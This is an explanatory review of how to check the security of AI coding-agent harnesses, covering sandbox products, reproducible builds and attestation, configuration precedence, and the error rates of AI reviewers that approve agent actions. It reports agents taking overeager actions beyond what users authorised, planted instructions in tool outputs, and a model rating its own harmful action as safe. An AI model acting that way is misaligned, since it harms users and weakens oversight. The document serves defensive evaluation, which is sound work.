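Sandbox mechanisms also differ, even when each works as designed. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products that developers use to run AI-generated code. Arrakis, E2B and microsandbox use microVMs (small virtual machines), gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the program and the real one, and Daytona uses ordinary containers.

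For the live tests, Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran each product on the same Linux machine with its default settings. Their six measures were:

1. How much of the host's kernel the sandbox uses, mainly counted in distinct system calls.
2. How many of 28 checks reveal details of the host to a program inside.
3. Which of seven standard Linux protections are on, and which the user could add.
4. How many vulnerabilities in the underlying engine became public over 24 months.
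5. How quickly fixes reach the product's users.
6. Whether the engine's developers publicly use fuzzing, which means testing a program with large numbers of generated inputs.

| Product | System calls, heavier workload | Checks that revealed host details | Protections users can't add without changing the product's code | Published engine vulnerabilities | Engine version | Public fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
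| Arrakis | 8 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Unchanged for 471 days | Fuzz tests compiled but not run |
| E2B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Unchanged for 399 days if self-hosted | None |
| microsandbox | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Current | None |
| gVisor | 41 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Current | Continuous |
| Daytona | 62 | 10 | 5 | 4 | Current | Limited |

Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to combine these results into one ranking because users have different priorities, which seems right. Arrakis has the fewest system calls but had missed two important fixes, while Daytona receives fixes promptly but shares the host's kernel. Microsandbox has no known vulnerabilities, but that may only mean that few people have searched, since it has no public fuzzing and no independent study of its engine.

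The abstract's claim that the three types of sandbox "separate cleanly on every architectural axis" is too strong. The system-call counts and host details do follow that pattern, but the paper's count of reachable kernel features does not. Of 14 kernel features associated with past attacks, a program inside the sandbox can reach 5 in gVisor, 7 in E2B, 11 in both microsandbox and Daytona, and 12 in Arrakis, a microVM product with the worst result of the five.

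Only some of the evidence came from running the products. The vulnerability, update and fuzzing results came from public records and repositories. The researchers mostly inferred from source code that users could add certain protections, without testing whether the product would still work with them. They clearly distinguish these inferences from test results.

The live measurements also had problems. An earlier check covered only the main thread of Arrakis's engine and found no seccomp filter. A check of every thread found one on 32 of 33, which reversed the verdict. One of Daytona's disk checks gave different results in two runs because of storage devices left over from earlier sandboxes. A good conformance test should start from a clean machine and examine the process that does the risky work.

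These results don't transfer directly to Codex, which uses none of the five products (Vaughan, 2026, *AI Code Sandbox Security Showdown*). Anthropic does use gVisor for the Claude.ai website, but its settings may differ from the defaults in the study.

### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose a tester runs 300 independent trials of a forbidden operation and the sandbox blocks all of them. If each trial has a probability *p* of getting through, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

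> (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If about 300 trials produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Even with a bound of 1%, an agent that attempted an operation that should be blocked 1,000 times could get through about ten times.

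Small experiments give much weaker bounds. Li and colleagues calculate that when something happens in five runs out of five, the true rate could be as low as 57%. They therefore report only that no exception occurred in five runs.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Running the same command 300 times on one laptop mostly repeats a single trial, because the sandbox handles the command the same way each time. Varying the commands, settings and machines provides more information, but the bound then applies only to the mix the tester sampled, so 300 successful trials on macOS put no bound on failures on Windows.

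A defect that random tests rarely trigger can still matter, because an adversary can choose inputs deliberately. Shaw ran 1,360 generated cases through Oathpost's four checkpoints, and five cases exposed a defect that the hand-written tests had missed. For one narrow type of numerical argument, one checkpoint never compared the action with the policy. Depending on the session's settings, the harness then either refused the action without recording a decision or failed to stop it.

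Five cases out of 1,360 is a failure rate of about 0.4%. A tester who drew 300 of those cases at random would have missed all five about 29% of the time, and would have correctly reported an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. An attacker who knew about the defect and could influence the model's output would choose that type of argument every time, so the failure rate at the affected checkpoint would be 100%.

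## Whether the running program matches the published code

Code reading and testing support each other only if the compiled file being tested was built from the source in the repository. If it was built from different source, a test of one command gives little evidence about any other. For software on the user's machine, signatures, build records and independent rebuilds can connect the file to the source to varying degrees. When the harness runs on the developer's server, users have no file to examine and need evidence from the server's hardware.

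### From a repository to a release

The script that builds and publishes Codex, OpenAI's *rust-release*, is itself public. In a copy from April 2026, GitHub's build service runs these steps whenever a developer at OpenAI puts a release tag on a commit:

1. Check that the tag matches the version number in the source.
2. Install a compiler and other tools, and for some Linux builds download a prebuilt copy of V8, a JavaScript engine.
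3. Compile Codex for macOS, Linux and Windows.
4. Sign the compiled files.
5. Package the files, post them on GitHub and send them to npm, the main registry for JavaScript software.

The same commit can produce different programs depending on compile-time options. Most of these options are harmless. In March, for example, OpenAI changed an optimisation setting because one of the Linux builds kept exceeding its 60-minute limit. But one option, a temporary build flag for the copy of Bubblewrap bundled with Codex on Linux, affected the sandbox. If that copy failed to compile, the build printed a warning and continued. The resulting program could therefore include the bundled Bubblewrap or lack it, and a reader of the source could not tell which version users had. OpenAI later removed the flag and made the build stop on failure.

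Dependencies can also make builds differ. The build script identifies a few of its outside tools by exact commit or version, but it identifies most by a version label such as `v6`, which the tool's owner can move to different code. It also installs the current versions of some system packages each time it runs. Someone who ran the script again at the same commit six months later could therefore get a different file, even if nobody had acted dishonestly.

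Packaging can change a program's settings. Google's script *prepare github release*, which prepares the version of Gemini CLI posted on GitHub, deletes several fields from the package's settings, including the address of the sandbox's container image. A reader who found that address in the repository could wrongly assume that the released package had it too.

### Thompson's compiler

Someone who reads the build scripts as well as the program can see all of these differences. But a program can also differ from its published code in a way that doesn't appear in any source code. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a C compiler with two hidden alterations. One added a secret way to log in when the compiler compiled the Unix login program, and the other added both alterations to any new version of the compiler it compiled.

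Thompson could delete the alterations from the compiler's source after compiling it once, because the compiled compiler would add them to every later version. Anyone who then read the source of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong. He concluded that no amount of reading source code can protect people from a program whose makers they can't trust. Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes his warning that other tools that handle programs, and even a processor's built-in microcode, could do the same and would be harder to detect.

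An altered Rust compiler could in principle leave out the call that wraps Codex's commands in a sandbox. There is no sign that this has happened, and the alteration would have to keep working as both the compiler and Codex changed. The risk is remote for most users, but reviewing Codex's repository cannot rule it out.

David A. Wheeler later developed a countermeasure that uses a second, unrelated compiler. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has no hidden alteration and compilation has no random variation, the final file is identical to the suspect compiler. An alteration would show up as a difference unless the second compiler contained it too. Users then have to trust only that the two compilers don't share the same alteration, which is much easier to believe than that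 any one compiler is unaltered.

### The back door in xz Utils

A more ordinary attack succeeded in 2024 against XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. An engineer found a back door after noticing that remote logins were using an unusual amount of processor time. He described it in the first public report, Openwall's *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). Part of the back door existed only in the release archives, the packaged source files from which Linux distributions built their own versions.

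In *xz backdoor*, the original maintainer, Larhzu, explains that a second maintainer, known as Jia Tan, created and signed the archives for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. The repository also contained malicious files, but they were harmless without trigger code that was never in the repository. A reviewer might have become suspicious of those files, but even a perfect review of the repository would not have found a working back door.

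The signatures on both archives were genuine. In a discussion among developers of Fedora, a Linux distribution, Adams (2024) pointed out that signing source code doesn't protect users from an untrustworthy signer. He suggested comparing each release archive with the public repository, which takes little effort and would have exposed the extra code in this case.

### What a signature, a build record and a rebuild each prove

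To sign a release, the developer computes its hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the file changes. The developer then signs the hash with a private key. The user's computer recomputes the hash from the downloaded file and checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the file hasn't changed since the holder of the private key signed it, but not which source code the holder compiled.

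A build-provenance record connects the file to a particular source and build script. npm's *Generating provenance statements* describes a system based on Sigstore, a set of public tools and services for signing software:

1. A cloud build service runs the developer's build script and issues a token that identifies the repository and the script.
2. Sigstore checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate containing that information.
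3. The build signs a record that links the package to its source code and build instructions.
4. Sigstore enters the record in a public log designed to reveal later tampering.

A user who has the file can then check the record with a tool such as GitHub's *gh attestation verify*. According to its manual page, the tool validates the identity of the build script, checks the signatures and confirms that the record refers to that file. If everything matches, and the build service can be trusted, the user knows where the file came from. The user still has to read the source and the build script because, as npm warns, a package with provenance can contain malicious code.

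With a reproducible build, users don't need to trust the build service. The developer publishes the source, the exact versions of the tools and the instructions, and removes accidental differences such as timestamps and folder names. An outsider compiles the source and compares the result's hash with that of the released file. A match proves that this source and these tools produce the released file, bit for bit. If several unrelated people get a match on their own machines, a compromised build server can't have added anything to the file. However, they could all be using the same altered compiler, so Thompson's problem remains. Every rebuild would also reproduce any flaw in the source.

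The xz case shows why it matters which source a rebuild starts from. Rebuilding from the release archive would have reproduced the back door exactly, and only a build from the repository would have come out different. A provenance record would have helped if distributions had accepted only archives that a public script generated from the repository, because the attacker would then have had to put the trigger code where reviewers could see it.

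Reproducible builds take work, but they are practical for large collections of software. Nesbitt (2026), in *Reproducible builds in language package managers*, reports that when developers of Debian, a version of Linux, first rebuilt its packages on a large scale in September 2013, 24% were reproducible. The figure for Debian's "trixie" release is now around 96% under controlled conditions. Debian also runs the stricter test that matters to users, which rebuilds the files it actually distributes.

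Single programs can meet the standard too. In May 2026, 0xB10C produced a file identical to the official 64-bit Linux release of Bitcoin Core 31.0, the main Bitcoin program (*Matching Hashes*, 2026). The official build uses a system called Guix, but 0xB10C used a different one, Nix. The match makes a hidden fault in either build system less likely, though it took three years of occasional work.

### What the open agents offer

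Codex has the best-documented release process of the three open packages. OpenAI signs the macOS version with an Apple certificate. Another version of the build script signs the Windows version through a Microsoft service. In December 2025, OpenAI added signatures for Linux using Sigstore, which it chose partly because Sigstore doesn't require a long-lived private key. Sigstore's certificate identifies the build, so a Linux signature also carries some of the information in a provenance record.

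Codex's npm packages have had full provenance records since version 0.38.0 in September 2025, when OpenAI announced that a provenance badge should now appear on the package's page. OpenAI uses trusted publishing, which creates these records by default, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025).

These records have a weakness that is visible only in the build script. The job that publishes to npm downloads finished packages from Codex's release page on GitHub instead of compiling them itself. The record therefore shows that OpenAI's script published the package, but users also have to trust that nobody replaced the file on the release page before the job downloaded it. That interval is normally short, and there is no evidence that anyone has replaced a file during it.

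Many users don't install Codex from npm. The project's September 2026 instructions begin with an installer that, according to OpenAI, downloads from the company's server by default and from GitHub if that fails. An npm provenance record doesn't directly cover a file from that server. A user could compare the hash of the installed program with the hash of the program in the npm package for the same version.

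Nobody appears to have published a bit-for-bit rebuild of a Codex release. Two open package collections, Guix and Nixpkgs, compile Codex from source. Guix has version 0.98.0, according to ecosyste.ms (2026). Nixpkgs uses different optimisation settings and substitutes a shared library for one that Codex normally includes, so its file shouldn't match OpenAI's. On macOS, a rebuild couldn't match directly because the released program contains a signature that only OpenAI can make, so the checker would have to remove the signature before comparing the files. Linux is the easier place to start because its signature is a separate file.

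People who compile Codex themselves don't need OpenAI's file to be reproducible. They know which source they used, and they trust their own compiler and the downloaded dependencies instead of OpenAI's build. This option is an advantage of an open harness, though few users will use it.

It is less clear whether Gemini CLI matches its published code. Google was still releasing new versions in August 2026, when its *Gemini CLI release notes* announced version 0.54.0. Google's *Gemini CLI releases* describes a weekly process in which an engineer starts one automated job that promotes each version to the next channel. It also describes a trial run that creates the packages without publishing them, so developers can inspect the contents. Both practices make it easier to compare a package with the repository, but neither proves where a given package came from.

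Anthropic's sandbox runtime is on npm with a link to its public repository, and ecosyste.ms' *@anthropic-ai/sandbox-runtime* listed 45 versions by April. Even a perfect provenance record for this package would not show which version Claude Code's closed-source core uses.

| Software | Developer's signature | Provenance record | Independent bit-for-bit rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Yes, on macOS, Linux and Windows | Yes, for npm packages | None known |
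| Gemini CLI | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
| Anthropic's sandbox runtime | Unclear | Unclear | None known |

Anyone who has installed the npm packages can check the provenance column by running `npm audit signatures`, which counts the packages with valid provenance records. In npm's sample output, all 1,267 packages have valid registry signatures, but only 74 have provenance records. A registry signature shows only that the file is the one npm distributes, so it is much weaker evidence about the source than a provenance record.

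### Claude Code and the March snapshot

Anthropic hasn't published the source code for Claude Code's core, so no one can check the shipped program by rebuilding it from published code. Rombaut left Claude Code out for this reason. Barbaste and colleagues used the leaked snapshot from March 2026, but the shipped program had reached version 2.1.206 by their July edition. They warn beside their main comparison table that the snapshot and the shipped program may differ.

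The snapshot is good evidence of how the developers designed the harness by March, including the order of its permission checks. It also shows that the harness ran a tool in parallel with others only if the tool's code declared this safe, which is a cautious default. Barbaste and colleagues suggest testing such claims against the shipped program and Anthropic's public Agent SDK, which makes the same tools available as a library. A tester could set a hook to refuse a harmless command and check whether the current program still blocks the command.

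But the snapshot can't show whether a particular check is in the program people use now. Claude Code began checking at startup for Ubuntu's restriction on Bubblewrap only in version 2.1.310, so someone reading the March code would wrongly conclude that the current program has no such check. Wrongly concluding that a check still applies is more dangerous. A route that went through a permission check in March could have gained an exception since then, and the old code wouldn't show it.

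Barbaste and colleagues call their analysis of Claude Code their "weakest link on reproducibility". Anyone can repeat their reading of the other ten agents by fetching the exact source from public Git history. To repeat the Claude Code analysis, readers would need a copy of leaked code, and they have no official version to confirm that the copy is complete and unaltered. The researchers follow Claude Code's changelog but rightly don't count it as source evidence.

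Their comparison of April with July includes Claude Code among its eight agents, but the newest Claude Code source they had was the March snapshot. So they can't have observed three months of changes to Claude Code the way they did for the open agents.

Using the snapshot was still better than leaving out one of the most popular agents, as long as readers treat the results as describing the March code.

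### Remote attestation

Users of a hosted agent have even less to work with, because they never receive the harness. OpenAI runs a cloud version of Codex, and part of Google's Antigravity harness is on a server. Publishing the source of such a harness would help, but outsiders still couldn't tell whether the server was running it. Remote attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software a distant machine has loaded, can supply this missing evidence. It usually works in four steps:

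1. **Measurement.** As the server starts, each piece of software computes the hash of the next piece before running it, and a protected part of the hardware stores the results.
2. **Signature.** The hardware signs these hashes with a private key that should never leave it. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to genuine hardware.
3. **Public log.** The operator enters the hashes of every approved release in a log that nobody can quietly rewrite.
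4. **Comparison.** The user's device checks the signature and looks for the same hashes in the log. Outsiders check that the logged hashes match the published software.

The user's device then encrypts its request so that only the attested server can read it. Otherwise, the operator could present one server's attestation and send the request to another server.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, is the best-known example in consumer AI. It runs on servers with Apple's own chips and handles Apple AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. The user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose measured software appears in the public log, so a secret version of the software would receive no requests unless the operator logged it. Apple promised to publish the software image of every production release, and it gives researchers a virtual environment for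 running that software on a Mac.

However, Apple has published the source code of only some of the components. For the rest, attestation strongly links the server to a published compiled program, but researchers have to analyse that program without its source. A reproducible build could link the compiled program to published source code. If a hosted agent's harness were open source and reproducible, outsiders could rebuild it, find its hash in the log and know that their reading of the source applied to the server.

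Other companies built similar systems in 2025, including Meta for AI features in WhatsApp and Google with its Private AI Compute. All three systems are mainly meant to stop the operator from seeing users' data. Someone who gives an agent access to their files also cares whether the harness asks for permission before it acts. Attestation could help with this too, since the measured software can include the permission system. But agents are harder to cover than single requests. Apple designed its servers to keep no user data after answering a request, whereas an agent may work for hours, store files and passwords, and call remote tools on machines that nobody has attested.

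Even complete attestation would show only which software had loaded. If the harness has a flaw that lets some commands run outside the sandbox, the hardware will correctly identify the version but won't reveal the flaw. The public log helps here mainly by preserving evidence, so researchers who find the flaw later can tell which releases had it.

The scheme also depends on hardware that the operator physically controls. In October 2025, academic researchers reported that they had used physical access to a server to extract secret keys from protected systems on Intel and AMD processors, in some cases including attestation keys. Someone with an attestation key could sign a false statement about what a server was running. The research didn't cover Apple's chips, but Apple designs those chips, certifies their keys and operates the servers, so users must trust one company for all three.

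Attested hashes cover only what the designers chose to measure. If a server loads its approval rules from a database after it starts, an administrator can change the rules without changing any of the hashes.

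## Settings and hosted models that the code leaves open

Even on a user's own machine, an agent's limits can depend on rules that load after the program starts. Two people can install the same release of Codex, match both copies to the same commit and still have different limits, because Codex takes its limits from configuration files, command-line options and, for some customers, a server. What the code shows therefore applies only to the configuration that the person checking it assumed. Some decisions also go to a hosted model, and only tests can measure its errors.

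### Which setting wins

Codex can take a setting from at least five places. In February, Agent Safehouse ranked them as follows, with the strongest first:

1. Cloud requirements, which an administrator writes on OpenAI's website and Codex downloads
2. Managed device settings, which an employer sends to its Macs
3. The system file, `/etc/codex/config.toml`
4. The user's file, `~/.codex/config.toml`
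5. The project's file, `.codex/config.toml`

OpenAI's *Config basics* gives the last three the opposite order of precedence. The project's file overrides the user's, and the user's overrides the system file. Options that the user types at launch override all three.

The order affects safety. Suppose a user's own file keeps network access off, and the user downloads a project whose file turns it on. In Agent Safehouse's order, the user's setting overrides the project's. In OpenAI's order, Codex ignores the project's file until the user marks the project as trusted, and then the project's setting overrides the user's. Someone who relied on Agent Safehouse's list could therefore wrongly expect their own file to keep network access off in a trusted project.

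OpenAI's order is more likely to be right. A project file that could never override personal settings would be of little use, and Agent Safehouse quotes no code for its list, although it does for many other findings. The order could also have changed, since OpenAI's documentation is some months newer. OpenAI's *codex-core config loader*, a description in the repository from two weeks after Agent Safehouse's analysis, doesn't settle the question because its ranking leaves out the project file. Anyone with Codex installed could find out by putting different harmless values in the two files and checking which one takes effect.

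Agent Safehouse's list also mixes settings with limits on settings. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which users can change during a session but Codex restores at the next launch. "The administrator has set Codex to read-only" could describe either, so anyone claiming that staff can't switch a setting off has to specify that it is a requirement.

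Each requirements field takes its value from the first source that sets it, in this order: the cloud, managed device settings, and a system file called `requirements.toml`. Agent Safehouse was therefore right to rank cloud requirements highest.

### One user setting and the rule that blocks it

The line `sandbox_mode = "danger-full-access"` in a user's settings file removes the sandbox from every command. For that user, the claim that unapproved commands can write only in the workspace goes from confirmed to refuted, even though the program's source code hasn't changed.

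An administrator can prevent this with two lines in the requirements:

> `allowed_approval_policies = ["untrusted", "on-request"]`
>
> `allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]`

If the user's file conflicts with these rules, Codex falls back to a permitted value and notifies the user. The rules also block the command-line option for full access.

| User's setting | Administrator's rule | Limits on commands |
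|---|---|---|
| None | None | Writes only in the workspace, no network |
| Full access | None | None |
| Full access | Only read-only and workspace-write allowed | Those of a permitted mode |
| Workspace-write with network access on | Only read-only and workspace-write allowed | Writes only in the workspace, open network |

The rule in the last row restricts the sandbox mode, but workspace-write has its own network setting. A user who turns that setting on gives commands unrestricted outgoing access unless a proxy is also active. Administrators can constrain the traffic with separate network requirements, which OpenAI still labels experimental.

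Codex can start without an organisation's cloud requirements. It first looks for a valid copy on the machine and, if there is none, tries to download one. If the download fails, Codex "continues without the managed requirements layer", so it fails open. An organisation that can't accept this gap could also put the same rules in the device settings or the system file, since neither depends on a download at startup. The documentation describes this fallback, but only the organisation could find out how often it happens.

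Other details make it hard to infer the limits from a rule. If a user belongs to several groups with different requirements, Codex applies only the first matching set. A rule against reading certain files also covers less when Codex runs natively on Windows, where the rule applies to Codex's direct file tools but not to programs that a shell command starts.

Someone at the machine can find out which settings are in effect much more easily than an outsider can, because Codex's loader produces the combined configuration and records which source supplied each value. A claim about one session can therefore have a definite answer even when nobody could work it out from the repository.

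### What a server can change without a release

Codex's standing prompts also come from a server. Barbaste and colleagues found that the program includes a model catalogue, `models.json`, but refreshes it from OpenAI while running. For each model, the catalogue contains the prompt, the reasoning levels and the tool modes, which determine how the harness offers its tools. OpenAI can change all of these without releasing a new version of Codex. The older prompt files are still in the repository, although no code uses them, so someone searching there for Codex's instructions could easily quote one by mistake.

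The prompts have changed in ways that users would notice. The GPT-5.2 prompt instructed the model not to commit changes to a project's version history unless asked. The GPT-5.5 prompt omitted that rule, and the GPT-5.6 prompt doesn't contain the word "commit".

Mistral Vibe keeps its prompts in ordinary files, but GrowthBook, a service for running experiments on software, selects which prompt variant a session gets. Two people with the same release can therefore get different instructions. An outsider can read the files but cannot tell which variant a particular user had.

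None of these prompt changes loosens a limit that the operating system enforces. A prompt can also describe enforcement that doesn't exist. OpenCode gives the model a description of the editing tool in which an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that tracks which files the model has read.

Tool modes are harder to classify. If a different mode gave the model a tool that runs outside the sandbox, the agent could do more without any change to the enforcement code. But the catalogue is data, so it should only be able to select modes that the installed program already supports. A reviewer can deal with this by checking every mode in the source, including those not in use.

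Cloud requirements change enforced limits. So does the policy for a reviewer model, because harness code acts on the reviewer's verdict. OpenAI kept that policy out of the model catalogue. It wrote in a note on the change that the reviewer's instructions should come from the program's built-in default or an organisation's requirements, not from ordinary user settings. According to the current documentation, users can supply their own policy text, but an administrator's text takes precedence.

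### Codex CLI and Codex cloud

OpenAI also runs Codex as a cloud service, in containers it manages. OpenAI describes two phases. During setup, the container can use the network to install the software a project needs. The agent then starts work, offline unless the user has enabled internet access for that environment. Any passwords or keys the user configured are available during setup, and OpenAI removes them before the agent starts.

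OpenAI's cloud service protects users better than the command-line program in one respect, because a destructive command in the cloud can't reach their own computer. But the public client code provides almost no evidence about the service. The container's network rules, the change from one phase to the next and the removal of secrets all happen on OpenAI's machines, so checking the macOS sandbox profile, for example, can't show whether the service removes a key on time.

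Users can still test the service from inside. For example, they could configure a dummy key and have the agent look for it, or have the agent try to connect to a server they control. The result would apply only to that task on that day. OpenAI could later replace the containers, and without remote attestation users would have no direct way to know.

An organisation's requirements, such as a ban on full-access mode on laptops, may not apply to the cloud containers either. OpenAI lists the command-line program, the desktop app and the editor extension among the places where cloud-managed requirements apply, and elsewhere describes the same controls as covering "local Codex surfaces".

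### What public repositories reveal about real settings

*Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) searched 32,564 established GitHub projects for published configuration files belonging to five agents, to learn how people configure them. It initially found such files in 2,926 projects, and 2,853 remained after it excluded empty files, copies of other people's software and files of no recognised type.

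About 91% of the 2,853 projects had a context file, such as `AGENTS.md`, which gives the model instructions in ordinary prose. Settings files, where a sandbox mode would normally appear, were much rarer for most agents, and Galster and colleagues counted them without studying their contents in detail. Only four projects had any file specific to Codex, so the study is almost no help with Codex's permissions. It does suggest that most of what open-source developers publish for their agents is advice to the model, which the harness won't enforce.

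A larger follow-up, *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026), covers 4,738 repositories and includes the full text of 18,167 configuration files, so other researchers could examine the permissions in them, though there may be few. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) searched 10,008 repositories and confirmed only 31 permission matches, after a manual check removed six false ones. The paper calls this result indicative, because agents have no standard syntax for permissions and a few missed cases would change the figure noticeably.

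Even a perfect search would miss most of what determines a user's limits. The user's own settings file is in their home directory, and managed settings are on the employer's systems. Launch options and changes during a session don't appear in the project, so someone who always starts Codex in full-access mode leaves no sign of it there. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that some developers publish their personal settings in separate repositories. These developers are self-selected, though, and probably more careful about configuration than most.

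### What the developers know about their users

Anthropic has far better data because it can observe how people use Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips permission requests. In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent because an interpreter can run almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

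These figures show that a claim about default settings can be accurate but not apply to a large fraction of use. They don't show how much of that use was dangerous. Some people sensibly run an agent with full access inside a container or virtual machine, and the 25% may include many of them. The 25% is also a share of sessions, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. Anthropic published the figures to support a change of default, and nobody outside the company can check them.

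From 14 August, new sessions on several paid plans started in auto mode, where a classifier judges actions in place of the user, so the June figures are probably out of date. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run, and restores them when the user switches to another mode.

OpenAI has published less about its users and more about its own practice. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company configures Codex for its staff. The company's requirements permit only the read-only and workspace-write modes. Network traffic goes through a proxy that allows some sites, blocks others and requests approval for unfamiliar ones. Some routine commands, such as those for viewing proposed code changes on GitHub, run outside the sandbox without approval.

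The sample configuration also makes the whole `~/development` folder writable, so an agent working on one project could change the others in that folder. OpenAI's setup is stricter than a new installation about full access but looser about files and networking. The company publishes extracts from its configuration and says settings can vary by team, so even this unusually open account doesn't show what limits apply to a particular employee.

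*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal traffic, a "sizable minority" of users had allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex in full-access mode. OpenAI has given no figure comparable to Anthropic's 25%, although Codex can log approval decisions and blocked connections for organisations that turn logging on.

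### When a model makes the decision

People tire of answering permission requests, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of them. Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer a model that can answer requests in the user's place. Codex's version is called Auto-review, and its code is in the `guardian` folder. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a second Codex agent judges requests that would otherwise go to a person, such as a command that needs to leave the sandbox or an edit outside the writable folders. Actions that the sandbox already allows go ahead without review.

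The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls with their outputs, and the proposed action, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Its default policy requires it to deny critical-risk actions and to allow high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorisation. After three denials in a row, the harness interrupts the agent's turn. Anyone can check the policy and the three-denial rule in the repository, and Li and colleagues' tests confirmed that a broken review blocks the action.

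Claude Code's classifier covers a wider range of actions. Outsiders know its design mainly from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, since the core of the harness is closed. The classifier doesn't review file reads or edits to files inside the project, but it does review most other actions, including shell commands that no narrow user rule allows. A fast check gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking, and a slower check then reasons about only the actions the fast one flags.

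Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about what a reviewer should see, and reading their designs can't settle which works better. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose, so that it can't sway the classifier towards approval, and removes tool outputs because they may contain planted instructions. The classifier then has no way to check whether the agent found a job number in a real list or invented it. Anthropic reports that including the removed material made the classifier worse on its test of overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help goes beyond what the user authorised. OpenAI's reviewer gets both the prose and the tool outputs, and Trębacz and colleagues report no test of removing them.

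OpenHands has a method that needs less computation, in which the model that proposes an action also rates its risk. Barbaste and colleagues list a section called `SecurityRiskAssessment` in its system prompt. A planted instruction that gets the model to propose a harmful action could also get it to rate that action as safe. When OpenHands runs several checks, it uses the highest risk rating, so a low self-rating can't override a higher rating from another check. If the self-rating is the only check, the code provides little protection against a wrong rating.

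### How often the reviewers are wrong

Measuring a reviewer's errors requires a set of actions that somebody has already judged. Trębacz and colleagues used real requests from OpenAI staff and synthetic dangerous cases. Anthropic used its employees' tool calls, a small set of real overeager actions and synthetic attempts to leak data. *Measuring the Permission Gate* claims to be the first independent evaluation of Claude Code's auto mode, and Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the evaluation's main result.

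| Reviewer | Test | Size | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Real requests that users had approved | Not given | 0.9% | |
| Codex | Synthetic overeager actions | Not given | | 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic attacks using planted instructions | Not given | | 0.7% |
| Claude Code | Real tool calls | 10,000 | 0.4% | |
| Claude Code | Real overeager actions | 52 | | 17% |
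| Claude Code | Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | Ambiguous tasks, tested independently | 128 scenarios | | 81% |

The 0.9% for Codex comes from comparing the reviewer with users who may have approved requests without much thought. A reviewer that approved everything would have scored a perfect 0% on this test. The 0.7% covers only attacks that run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and tampering with data, the reviewer missed 9.8%. They say most of those cases weren't serious enough to block, which is plausible but depends on their judgment of what is serious.

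For Claude Code, the 17% miss rate is the most realistic of Anthropic's figures but also the least precise. The classifier missed about nine of 52 actions, which gives a standard 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a set of proposed changes doesn't clearly authorise overwriting shared history.

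Anthropic also chose how to trade off missing overeager actions against blocking harmless ones. The fast check alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the slower check cut the needless blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. It is therefore hard to judge a reviewer's quality from its miss rate without also knowing its false-alarm rate.

The independent figure of 81% and Anthropic's 17% come from tests that measured different things. *Measuring the Permission Gate* used tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets or acceptable risk were not, and the classifier tends to misjudge what the user has consented to. Many of the missed actions were also file edits inside the project, which, by design, the classifier never checks. Neither figure gives the rate for ordinary users, but Anthropic's is the better guide to the actions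 its staff had trouble with, and the independent one shows how auto mode can perform when instructions are vague.

### Compared with people, and under attack

A reviewer that misses one dangerous action in six could still catch more than a tired person. To test this, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

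This is strong evidence that routine approval requests protect people poorly, but weaker evidence of how much better the classifier is in real work. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. An inserted command may also have been easy for a classifier to spot because it probably had little to do with the user's request, whereas the dangerous command in a real overeager action usually looks like part of the task.

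Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, versus 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes and may have used them for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

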